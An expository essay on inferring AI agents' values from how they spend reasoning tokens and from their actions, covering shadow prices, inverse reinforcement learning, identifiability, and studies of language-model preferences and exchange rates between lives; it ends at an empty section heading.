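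### The price of thinking

Suppose an agent has B tokens to divide among several tasks. Success on task i is worth v_i, and spending t_i tokens gives a probability p_i(t_i) of success. The agent maximises Σ v_i p_i(t_i), and the t_i have to add up to B. If another token would add more expected value on one task than on a second, the agent could do better by moving a token from the second to the first. At the best division, every task that gets any tokens therefore satisfies

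v_i × p_i′(t_i) = λ,

where p_i′ is the marginal gain in success from one more token. The common level λ is the shadow price of compute.

The idea of assigning a value to each computation comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual choice minus the utility lost by taking time to compute. Suppose a chess program rates one move at 10 and another at 5, and further analysis could raise the second rating to 8 at most. That analysis is worthless because the program would play the first move anyway. Resource-rational analysis, which Lieder and Griffiths set out in 2020, applies the same reasoning to people, modeling human thinking as the best use of limited mental resources.

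Some choices about compute are all or nothing, so they give only a bound on how much the agent values success. Zhu, in *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Designed as Marginal Token Allocators*, compares a cheap model that succeeds 70% of the time and costs 1 with a better one that succeeds 90% of the time and costs 5. The better model is worth its price if success is worth more than 4/0.2 = 20. If the cheap model also has a 5% chance of a harmful action, against 1% for the better one, and each such action does 50 worth of damage, the threshold drops to 10. An analyst who left out that risk would conclude that an agent choosing the better model values success at more than 20, when the agent might value it at only 11.

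### Two tasks and 600 tokens

To invert the rule, an analyst needs to know how the chance of success rises with thinking. Suppose it is 1 − exp(−t/T), where a larger T means a harder task, with T = 100 for task 1 and T = 200 for task 2. An agent with 600 tokens spends 200 on task 1 and 400 on task 2. The marginal gains are

- task 1: exp(−2)/100 = 0.00135 per token
- task 2: exp(−2)/200 = 0.00068 per token

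The last token on task 2 did half as much good, so the agent must value success there twice as much.

Most of the extra thinking on task 2 is due to its difficulty. If the agent valued the two tasks equally, it would still spend 354 tokens on task 2 and 246 on task 1. Doubling the value of task 2 moves only 46 more tokens to it. But a harder task doesn't always get more thinking. With T = 2,000 for task 2 and equal values, the agent would spend 286 tokens on task 2 and 314 on task 1, because additional thinking would improve the result on task 2 so slowly.

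The inversion also has to use the returns that the agent expects, which may not be the real ones. If the agent wrongly believes that T is 400 for task 2, it expects a marginal gain there of exp(−1)/400 = 0.00092, and the same split implies that it values task 2 only 1.47 times as much. A second budget separates the two explanations:

| | Agent believes T = 200 | Agent believes T = 400 |
|---|---|---|
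| Value of task 2 relative to task 1 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Split of 600 tokens | 200 and 400 | 200 and 400 |
| Split of 900 tokens | 300 and 600 | 260 and 640 |

An agent that overestimates the difficulty of task 2 expects thinking to keep helping on that task for longer, so it puts more of the additional tokens there.

Values are easiest to infer when returns are logarithmic, so that the agent maximises Σ v_i ln t_i. Then v_i/t_i = λ for every task, and each task's share of the tokens equals its share of the total value. The marginal value of a token, λ, is the total value divided by the budget. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) derives the logarithmic form from the assumption that changing the unit of the resource only adds a constant to the total. Under that assumption, a task's difficulty doesn't affect its allocation either, because a task that needs twice as many tokens has returns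 of v ln(t/2), which differ from v ln t only by a constant.

Real success rates can't keep growing logarithmically with compute, because they can't exceed 100%. One agent above valued both tasks equally and split its compute 246 to 354 between them. An analyst who assumed logarithmic returns would wrongly conclude that it valued task 2 at 1.44 times the value of task 1.

### Tasks that get no tokens

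The exponential curve also overestimates the usefulness of short attempts. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a small mathematics model in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* and found that its accuracy stayed near zero until the answer reached a certain length, then rose quickly and levelled off. They model the usefulness of t tokens as zero up to a threshold τ and as α(t − τ)exp(−β(t − τ)) after it. Under this model, equal marginal gains across tasks don't guarantee an optimal allocation. A task should get t tokens only if their usefulness exceeds λt, where λ is the shadow price of a token, and otherwise it should get none.

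An agent can therefore give no tokens to the task it values more. Suppose two tasks both have T = 100, but thinking about the second has no effect until the agent has used 500 tokens on it. With a budget of 600, an agent that valued the second task 1.4 times as much as the first would do best to use all 600 tokens on the first. Someone who took the second task's zero tokens as a lack of interest would get the order of the agent's values wrong.

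Wan and colleagues use the price to run language models with less compute. A separate program predicts each question's threshold, searches for the price at which total demand for tokens equals the budget, and sets the token limits. When tokens were scarce, accuracy was up to three times as high as when they were divided equally. But the program sets this price, much as the load-balancing rule sets the prices on experts, so the price would not be evidence of what the language model values.

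### What response times reveal about people

Economists have inferred preferences from how long people take to choose, but a long time has a different meaning in that setting. People usually decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the options are nearly tied. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses this pattern to solve a problem with noisy choices. Someone who picks an apple over an orange 60 times out of 100 may still prefer oranges on average, because they could slightly prefer the apple on most days and strongly prefer the orange on the others.

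Response times can rule this out. Let w be the apple's advantage over the orange at the moment of choice, and suppose that a larger advantage in either direction always makes the choice faster. If apples were chosen at least as often as oranges within one second, within two seconds, and within every other cut-off, then large positive values of w are at least as common as equally large negative ones, however large is defined. The average of w therefore can't be negative, whatever the shape of the noise. If most of the orange choices were faster than the apple choices, the 60 apple choices wouldn't determine the sign of the average.

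A slow choice is therefore a sign that the options are close in value, but it is little evidence of how much is at stake. The same could be true when a language model reasons at length about which of two requests to carry out. Token counts are evidence of a task's value to the agent only when the agent is trying to succeed at the task, not when it is deciding between options.

### Inferring the budget together with the goal

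Analysts can often see what an agent did but not how long it thought. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers the amount of thinking along with the agent's preferences. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to reach, but settles for the blue star when the route to the orange one takes longer to find. An analyst who assumed unlimited thinking would conclude that the agent's preference keeps reversing, but a single fixed preference could explain both choices if the agent looks only a few steps ahead.

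One method assumes that the agent runs a known search algorithm and stops when its budget runs out. It calculates how likely the observed actions would be under each possible budget, then finds the combination of rewards and budget distribution that best fits those actions. This is computationally practical when the algorithm works in stages, because a search to depth 20 passes through every shallower depth.

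Jacob and colleagues tested the method on five simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. It recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. The usual model, in which agents choose the best action with random errors, predicted 20% and did not clearly distinguish the five agents. Jacob and colleagues attribute their method's remaining errors to the inferred rewards. The method therefore recovered how far the agents looked ahead better than it recovered their rewards, even though the simulation used the algorithm that the method assumed. The researchers also applied the method to people describing colours to a partner and playing chess, where the inferred budgets correlated with skill and task difficulty.

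Some networks use extra actions to gain time to compute. Researchers trained a small recurrent network to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network does a fixed amount of computation per move, and in hard positions it sometimes walks in a circle before continuing. When the researchers gave it extra computation before its first move, most of the early circling disappeared, which suggests that the network had been using those moves to plan.

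The training reward subtracts 0.1 for each move and adds 10 for solving the puzzle, so pacing for four extra moves is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a solution by at least 4 percentage points (ignoring the smaller rewards for single boxes and any discounting of later rewards). Because this reward is known, one could measure whether the network paces only when it is worthwhile. If the reward were unknown, the pacing would reveal at most the ratio between the value of a solution and the penalty for a move.

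### Difficulty and training habits

A language model answering one question at a time has no shared budget either. It stops when the benefit of another token no longer seems to outweigh the penalty for length, which comes largely from training. A trainer can set this penalty directly. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) trains models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus L/L_max, where L is the length of the reasoning and L_max is a fixed maximum, so each token lowers the reward by exactly 1/L_max of the value of a correct answer. A second version adds L/L_max instead, so each token raises the reward. A model trained that way would think for a long time about every question, regardless of how much the answer was worth.

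The same work compares length with accuracy in three sizes of the Qwen3 model. For questions that a model solves only some of the time, accuracy peaks near the typical length of its correct answers. For easy and very hard questions, length makes little difference. The longest answers may be the ones where the model had already gone wrong, so these results don't show what would have happened if it had stopped earlier. If extra tokens past the peak do lower accuracy, no positive value placed on accuracy could justify generating them.

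Difficulty also has to be measured relative to the model being studied. In audio models, *Think Smart, Not Hard* (2025) finds that reasoning gets longer as questions get harder for the model. When humans rate the difficulty, the same models reason longest about the easy and hard questions and least about the medium ones. An analyst who used the human ratings might wrongly conclude that the models have a special interest in easy questions.

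### Exams with one budget

The most direct tests give a model several questions to answer within one budget. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) set exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions and told seven models to maximise their total score. The models saw every question and its points at the start and could work in any order. In one version, each question was randomly assigned between 1 and 15 points, regardless of difficulty or position. In another, all questions were worth the same. The table gives the average correlation between the tokens spent on a question and three of its properties.

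| Questions in the exam | Points | Difficulty | Position in the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.26 | −0.38 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.48 |

The models spent the most tokens on the earliest questions, and the points hardly mattered. A weak correlation between points and tokens wouldn't by itself prove that the models ignored the points, since doubling a task's value moved only 46 of 600 tokens in the example above. Fan and colleagues therefore also measured how many tokens each model needed for each question on its own, and ranked the questions by points per token. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions that the models worked on had a 59% overlap with the top-ranked questions, the same as a random selection would have, and a 76% overlap with the earliest questions.

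Asking the models for a plan did not fix this. On 20-question exams, the request raised the share of questions that the open-weight models seriously attempted from 40% to 54%, but the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The study tested only open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, so stronger models may do better.

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on sets of six problems that shared a compute budget and were worth one point each. They first ran every problem alone at several budgets, five times at each, to measure how success rises with compute. From these curves they calculated the best division of the shared budget. That division beat the model's own result in 71 of 72 comparisons, and by an average of 1.16 correct answers out of six when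 the models had no tools. At the tightest budgets, the models spent 21% to 53% of their output on the first problem, compared with 17% for an equal share, even though the problems were in random order.

Every problem was worth the same, so a sound inversion of these data should return equal values. Inversion would instead tend to assign high values to the problems that came first, and the error could be large. Suppose an agent divides 600 tokens between two identical tasks with T = 100, and out of habit spends 400 on the first and 200 on the second. The marginal gains are exp(−4)/100 and exp(−2)/100, so the agent would appear to value the first task 7.4 times as much as the second.

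Poor calibration causes similar errors. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, asked 20 models to plan ahead which of about 30 problems to attempt and how many tokens to give each. They scored the plans on a scale where 0 matches attempting the problems in a random order and 1 matches a planner that knows in advance how many tokens each problem will take and whether the model will solve it. The average score was 0.10 when the token limits were only advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. Replacing the limits with each problem's measured token use plus 20%, within the same token total, closed 89% of the gap between the two scores. The models had therefore misjudged how much thinking the problems needed. An analyst who inferred the models' values from their plans and the measured token use would mistake those misjudgements for values.

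### Promised rewards and favoured outcomes

Points in an exam are values that the experimenter assigns. To find values that a model already has, researchers have varied who benefits from its work. In an exploratory experiment, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Sending money to one recipient should be no harder than sending it to another, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference. But putting more effort into a transfer doesn't necessarily mean thinking about it for longer.

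Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found no evidence that models write better when the work benefits an outcome they prefer. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. They then told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund one of those outcomes. Judges preferred the version written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

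This null result is informative because the same set-up detected other influences on writing quality. Text written after the models were urged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, and attaching a harmful outcome to success lowered the win rate to 40.5%. The models could evidently write better or worse, but the prospect of an outcome they ranked highly did not change how well they wrote. A model might still have thought longer for a favoured outcome without producing better text, since Zhou and Ackerman measured quality and not the length of the reasoning.

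Promises of money have also had little effect. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 models a payment for each correct answer on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found no detectable change in accuracy. But they had limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and set reasoning effort to high wherever they could, which left the models little room to try harder.

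Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models, including GPT-4o, how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings correlated weakly with response length, at 0.18 to 0.30. This correlation could come from the kind of task rather than motivation, because coding tasks tended to get high ratings and repetitive tasks low ones, and the two call for responses of different lengths. Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the prompt while keeping the task fixed. The models gave shorter responses when told that a task was meaningless, while promises of reward had mixed effects. However, a model could also shorten its response because "meaningless" suggests that the user wants a brief answer.

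### Swapping the stakes

A model may reason for a long time about a question because the answer matters to it, because the question is hard, because it misjudges how much thinking will help, or because training or the order of the prompt has made it think for longer. If an experimenter moves the stakes from one question to another, only the reasoning due to the first cause should move with them. Suppose two questions share a reasoning budget, and a correct answer to the first benefits recipient A while a correct answer to the second benefits recipient B. The experimenter records how the model splits the budget, swaps the recipients while keeping everything else the same, and records the split again.

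With the exponential curve, if the first question gets Δ more tokens when it benefits A than when it benefits B, then

2 ln(v_A/v_B) = Δ(1/T_1 + 1/T_2).

Anything that adds the same number of tokens to a question both times cancels out, including a habit of favouring the first question. The sign of Δ shows which recipient the model values more, whatever it believes about T_1 and T_2. In the earlier example, with one recipient worth twice as much as the other, the swap moves 92 tokens. The estimated size of the preference still depends on what the analyst assumes the model believes. An analyst who used T = 400 for the second task instead of 200 would estimate the ratio as 1.78 instead of 2. Testing a second budget, or asking the model to plan its token use in advance, as Al Nazi and Roy Dipta did, would help identify the model's beliefs.

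Published studies have done parts of this experiment, but none appears to have combined them. Fan and colleagues assigned the stakes at random under a shared budget, but the stakes were points they had instructed the models to pursue. Wang and colleagues measured the curves of success but kept the stakes equal. Zhou and Ackerman swapped outcomes that the models rank differently, without a shared budget. Experimenters could also use tasks that models reliably choose over others as stakes, by offering them as rewards. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) identified such tasks in 20 models.

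If the swap moved few tokens, either the recipients matter little to the model or it doesn't allocate its thinking by value. To tell these apart, the experimenter could include pairs of questions worth 1 and 15 points and swap the points in the same way. If swapping the points also moves few tokens, the small effect of the first swap is no evidence that the model is indifferent between the recipients.

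## Inferring values from an agent's actions

Researchers have inferred goals from agents' actions for much longer than from token counts, which show how much effort an agent puts into a task. Actions show which outcomes an agent brings about when others are available. The standard model of an agent that acts over time is a linear program of the same form as flux balance analysis, so it has shadow prices and an ambiguity like the one in cells.

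### The value of a state as a shadow price

A Markov decision problem consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state s, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a) for each action. The agent maximises its total reward, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, discounted in the same way. The total reward is then the weighted sum Σ x(s, a) r(s, a). An agent can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there, so for every state s

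Σₐ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where the last sum covers every state s′ and action a′. This flow conservation is linear, like mass balance in a cell, and the two problems match term by term.

| Flux balance analysis | Markov decision problem |
|---|---|
| Metabolite | State |
| Reaction | Action in a state |
| Flux | Discounted frequency of the action |
| Mass balance | Flow conservation |
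| Weight in the objective | Reward |
| Shadow price of a metabolite | Value of a state |

The dual problem gives each state a price V(s) and minimises the total price of the starting states, subject to

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

for every action, where E[V(s′)] is the expected price of the next state. By complementary slackness, the two sides are equal for any action the agent takes. The price is therefore what reinforcement learning researchers call the value function, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards.

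Suppose γ is 1/2 and a robot starts at a base connected to a mine by a corridor. Waiting at the base earns 1 per step. Digging at the mine earns 8 per step, and the robot can keep digging forever. Moving earns nothing.

| State and price | Action | Reward | Reward plus half the next state's price | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 4 | Go to corridor | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Base, 4 | Wait | 1 | 3 | 1 |
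| Corridor, 8 | Go to mine | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Corridor, 8 | Return to base | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Mine, 16 | Dig | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Mine, 16 | Leave | 0 | 4 | 12 |

The best plan is to walk to the mine and dig. The discounted number of digs is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or 0.5, so the total reward is 4, which equals the price of the base. Adding 0.1 of a start in the corridor would raise the number of digs to 0.6 and the total reward to 4.8, a gain of 8 per start, which is the corridor's price.

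The corridor earns no reward, but it has a value of 8 because it leads to the mine. If the door to the mine jammed half the time, the corridor's value would fall to 5.33, although the robot's goal would be the same. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that research on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) often confuses reward with value. When Miriam gets a flu vaccine, a program that infers rewards from her actions may infer that she finds vaccination itself rewarding, when she values it because it makes flu less likely. If flu is worth −10 to her and the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, the vaccine is worth 2 to her. It would be worth nothing if she were already immune.

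### Many rewards for the same actions

Now suppose an analyst knows the map and the discount factor, watches the robot walk to the mine and dig, and wants to infer its rewards. Rearranging the dual constraint gives every reward that would make this behaviour optimal:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − k(s, a).

Here V can be any list of numbers, one for each state. The shortfall k must be zero for the actions the robot takes and can be zero or positive for the others.

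All these rewards work because, in their discounted sum along any path, the state value subtracted at the end of each step cancels the value added at the start of the next. The total is the value of the starting state minus the discounted shortfalls, so the robot does best by taking only actions with no shortfall.

The analyst can learn from the robot's behaviour which shortfalls are zero, but nothing about V. V is therefore the part of the reward that optimal behaviour does not determine, much as mass balance does not determine part of a cell's objective. The table shows three rewards with the same shortfalls but different values of V for the base, corridor and mine.

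| Action | Prices 4, 8, 16 | Prices 0, 0, 0 | Prices 0, 6, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to corridor (taken) | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Wait | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Go to mine (taken) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Return to base | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Dig (taken) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave | 0 | −12 | −15 |

The first reward function rewards the robot for digging. The second gives it no reward for what it does and penalizes it for doing anything else. The third rewards it for going from the corridor into the mine and gives it nothing for digging there.

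Engineers use this freedom when they train agents. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that, for any function Φ, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ never changes the best behaviour. This technique, called potential shaping, lets a trainer reward a robot for getting closer to the mine without teaching it to pace back and forth for the bonus. The free part of the inferred reward has the same form, with Φ = −V.

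*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the set of rewards that fit a known policy, a rule that gives the action for each state. Ng and Russell had natural systems in mind as well as robots. They also considered rewards that depend only on the state. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that such a reward cancels when we compare actions, because it is the same for every action in a state. Each action the agent takes must therefore lead to a next state with at least as high an expected value as the alternatives, where a state's value is the future reward expected from it.

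In the example, this means only that the mine's reward can't be below the corridor's, nor the corridor's below the base's. Rewards of 0 at the base, 0 in the corridor and 8 at the mine satisfy this, as do rewards of 0, 3 and 5. All-zero rewards also fit, as they do for any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore suggested using a linear program to find the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the largest margin. With limits on the size of the rewards and a suitable penalty on large ones, their method would assign reward only to the mine. It would do so even if the true rewards were 0, 3 and 5, because the robot would behave identically.

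*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) estimates the whole set of rewards that fit a fixed batch of observations, instead of using a heuristic to select one. An analyst can then check whether a conclusion holds for every reward in the set, which is safer than relying on a single reward.

### Noise, a second environment and a wrong discount rate

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than a perfect one. Suppose it gets a bonus for randomness, τ times the entropy of its choices, like the bonus in the formula for attention weights. It then takes each action with a probability π(a | s) that rises smoothly with the action's value, and its reward must satisfy

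r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] + τ ln π(a | s).

Here the shortfall is −τ ln π(a | s), which the analyst can calculate from the action's frequency if τ is known. An action that the agent takes 10% of the time has a shortfall of 2.3τ. The action frequencies still do not determine the values of the states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing the same agent in a sufficiently different second environment, or with a different discount factor, can determine the reward up to a constant.

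Changing the environment also helps distinguish between rewards that explain the perfectly rational robot's original behaviour equally well. Suppose someone blocks the door, so that the robot stays in the corridor when it tries to enter the mine. If its reward is 1 for waiting and 8 for digging, it will return to the base and wait there. If it has the reward from the table whose prices are all zero, it gets 0 for trying the door and −6 for returning, so it will push at the blocked door forever.

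*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes to a reward cannot be detected from each kind of data. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the analyst will use the reward. To predict the robot's behaviour on the same map, the analyst can use any reward that fits with the same shortfalls, but that reward can fail on a map with different connections.

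A wrong assumption about the agent is more dangerous than the ambiguity, because more data won't correct it. Suppose digging earns only 3 per step. With γ = 1/2, walking to the mine is worth 1.5 and waiting at the base is worth 2, so the robot waits. An analyst who assumes that γ is 0.9 would calculate that the walk is worthwhile for any digging reward above 1.23, and would wrongly conclude that the robot values a step of digging at no more than that. Skalse and Abate found in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the standard models of behaviour are not robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment.

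### Inferring limits instead of goals

The robot might also stay away from the mine because of a rule. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes the reward is known and infers the constraints the agent follows. Scobee and Sastry introduced a widely used approach in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They calculate what an agent with the known reward would probably do if nothing were forbidden, then look for states it would often visit or actions it would often take that the observed agent avoids. The method adds the constraint that best explains the difference, then repeats the process. Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to larger problems by training a neural network to recognise forbidden actions.

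Inferring values from an agent's actions has its own ambiguity. A robot that would earn 8 from digging may stay at the base because the mine, the corridor or the step into the corridor is off limits. Its behaviour is the same in each case.

Limits and rewards can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose digging earns 8 but a rule limits the discounted number of digs to 0.3. The robot would go to the mine with probability 0.6 and otherwise wait at the base, earning a total of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. Raising the limit to 0.4 would raise the total to 3.6, so the limit has a shadow price of 4 per dig. An analyst who didn't know about the rule would conclude that digging is worth only 8 − 4 = 4 to the robot, because at that value the robot would be indifferent between going and waiting.

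Changing the reward for waiting would expose the mistake. If the reward falls from 1 to 0.5, a robot that values digging at 4 will always go to the mine, and its discounted number of digs will rise to 0.5. For a robot under the rule, that number will stay at 0.3, and the shadow price of the limit will rise to 6. Leaving out the protein limit in the toy cell example caused the same confusion, which had a similar remedy.

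### Reward and rationality

So far, the analyst has assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent as a reward and a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward into a policy. The analyst sees only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy.

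The robot that walks to the mine could be a perfect maximiser that likes digging. It could also be a perfect minimiser that hates digging and always does the worst thing for itself. Or it could have no preferences and a planner that ignores rewards and follows a fixed list of moves. Someone who wanted to help the robot would let it dig more in the first case, stop it from digging in the second, and have no reason to do either in the third.

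Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity can't, in general, rule out the strange explanations, because they are about as simple as the simplest pair of planner and reward that produces the policy. For example, an agent that minimises the negative of a reward acts the same as one that maximises the reward, and describing it takes only two extra minus signs. More observations wouldn't help, because the policy in their proof already specifies what the agent would do in every situation. The analyst needs an assumption about how the agent errs, such as that it usually chooses better actions over worse ones. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, but behaviour alone can't justify them.

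### Looking inside the agent

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment to the word "approximates" in Wentworth's post on embedded agency, calling it "so loose as to be deeply misleading". He gave the example of a robot that fires a laser at anything blue. If someone projects a blue hologram in front of it, the robot will keep firing at the hologram and never at the projector, because it follows a rule about blue pixels. An observer might describe the robot as maximising utility by minimising the amount of blue in the world, but that description wrongly predicts that it will fire at the projector.

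The formula for rewards supports Ngo's objection. An analyst can set the shortfall to zero for whatever actions an agent takes and to a positive number for all others, so saying that the agent maximises some reward does not rule out any behaviour.

Wentworth took Ngo's underlying argument to be that we can't observe what an agent would have done in other circumstances, and so can't map its utility function unless that function is very simple. Wentworth replied that this treats the agent as a black box. Someone who knows the agent's internal workings can calculate how it would behave in circumstances that never arose, and can also find out what it represents. For example, if they can find the agent's internal notion of travelling in circles, they can test whether it likes to travel that way by seeing what it computes with that notion.

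Wentworth also agreed with Ngo that the best-known theorem about utility, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, is a poor starting point. It assumes preferences over gambles with known probabilities. Wentworth preferred arguments that put the agent's model of the world first. These start from an agent that nobody can exploit through a series of bets, and derive probabilities under which the agent maximises expected utility.

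Calculating counterfactual behaviour would expose the laser robot and distinguish rewards that imply different actions when the door is blocked. It would not resolve the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which remains even when behaviour is fully known. For that problem, the more useful part of Wentworth's reply is his proposal to examine the computation. A robot that plans might store numbers like 4, 8 and 16 for the three places and update them when the door jams, while a robot with a fixed list of moves would have no such numbers. Finding them would be good evidence of planning, though the analyst would still have to show that the robot uses them to choose its actions.

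### Reward functions for language models

We can treat a language model as an agent whose state is the text so far and whose actions are the possible next tokens. If we set τ to 1 and the prices to zero, the formula for a noisy agent gives any language model a reward for each token equal to the logarithm of that token's probability. Even an untrained model with random weights is optimal for this reward, so a perfect fit gives no information about a model's goals.

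Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) applied IRL to language models with a known training goal, which was to avoid toxic text. The best of the recovered reward functions predicted human preferences with more than 80% accuracy. They also found that different reward functions could fit, so the method found a useful description of the training goal, but not necessarily the only one.

Most researchers ask language models to choose between options and fit a utility function to the answers. In an early study of this kind, *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods at various prices. The choices concerned risk, delayed payments, sharing with another person, and food.

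An agent's choices can be tested for consistency. Suppose a buyer with $10 chooses 2 apples and 4 pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2, then chooses 4 apples and 2 pears when the prices are reversed. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8. The buyer has therefore chosen each basket over the other when both were affordable, and no utility function that rises with the amount of each good can explain this. A common score for such data is the largest fraction of the budget that can be treated as available for other baskets without producing a contradiction, which here is 0.8.

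GPT-3.5 scored higher for consistency than human subjects in all four areas, but its scores fell when the researchers described the choices differently. A high score also doesn't identify the agent's utility function, since someone who always spends everything on apples and someone who always splits the money evenly are both perfectly consistent.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a much wider range of choices. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, with 500 outcomes in all. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, then fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome so that

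P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

One of their experiments tests whether the utility a model assigns to a state reflects the outcomes that state is likely to lead to. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that led to two outcomes with different probabilities. They checked whether a model's utilities for the starting situations matched the values implied by some reward on the outcomes. The match improved with model size and disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. This is better evidence of instrumental valuing than a consistent ranking, since a ranking could be consistent without reflecting cause and effect.

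The most widely discussed result concerned how models valued lives in different countries. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people, then compared the curves. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life.

An exchange rate can be extreme even when the choices used to calculate it are not. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same slope a, the variances add up to 1, and the model picks one person from the first country over one from the second 68% of the time. The difference in utility is then 0.46. If a is 1, one life in the first country is worth e^0.46, or 1.6, in the second. If a is 0.2, it is worth e^2.3, or 10. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that its choices depend little on the number of people.

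### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their rankings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed when they translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors, varied the phrasing and labels, or included long passages of unrelated software text. The rankings stayed highly correlated, but all these tests still used a forced choice.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the lives of people from every pair of 11 countries, presenting each pair in both orders. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

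Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models can express indifference in a forced choice. Asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders correctly treats "always A" as a 50–50 choice. However, averaging can't remove a habit of breaking ties by country, because the model would pick the same country in both orders.

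The neutral answers don't settle what GPT-4o values either, because developers may have trained it to say that all lives are equal. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than estimating exchange rates. A better test would keep the neutral option and vary how many people each choice saves. If nationality only breaks ties, the model should choose to save ten people over one wherever they live. If its exchange rate is at least 10 to 1, it should be indifferent or choose the one person when that person is from the country it favors.

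Other work has found that wording affects prices as well as rankings. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a choice between ordinary and premium products. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised the share of premium choices by 248%, which could be a sensible response to what the buyer wants. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised the share by 36%, which is harder to justify.

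*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that estimate a person's preferences from a written description. If a model estimates that one item is worth $900 to the person and another $600, it should also estimate that the person needs $300 in compensation for accepting the second instead of the first. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, so no single set of dollar values could reproduce them.

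Different prices can also reflect different beliefs. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that models assigned different compensation for a one-hour delay in different countries, and that some models were much more sensitive to wording than others. The paper notes that wages and living costs vary, so a model could consistently regard people's time as equally important and still give different amounts.

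### From stated choices to behaviour

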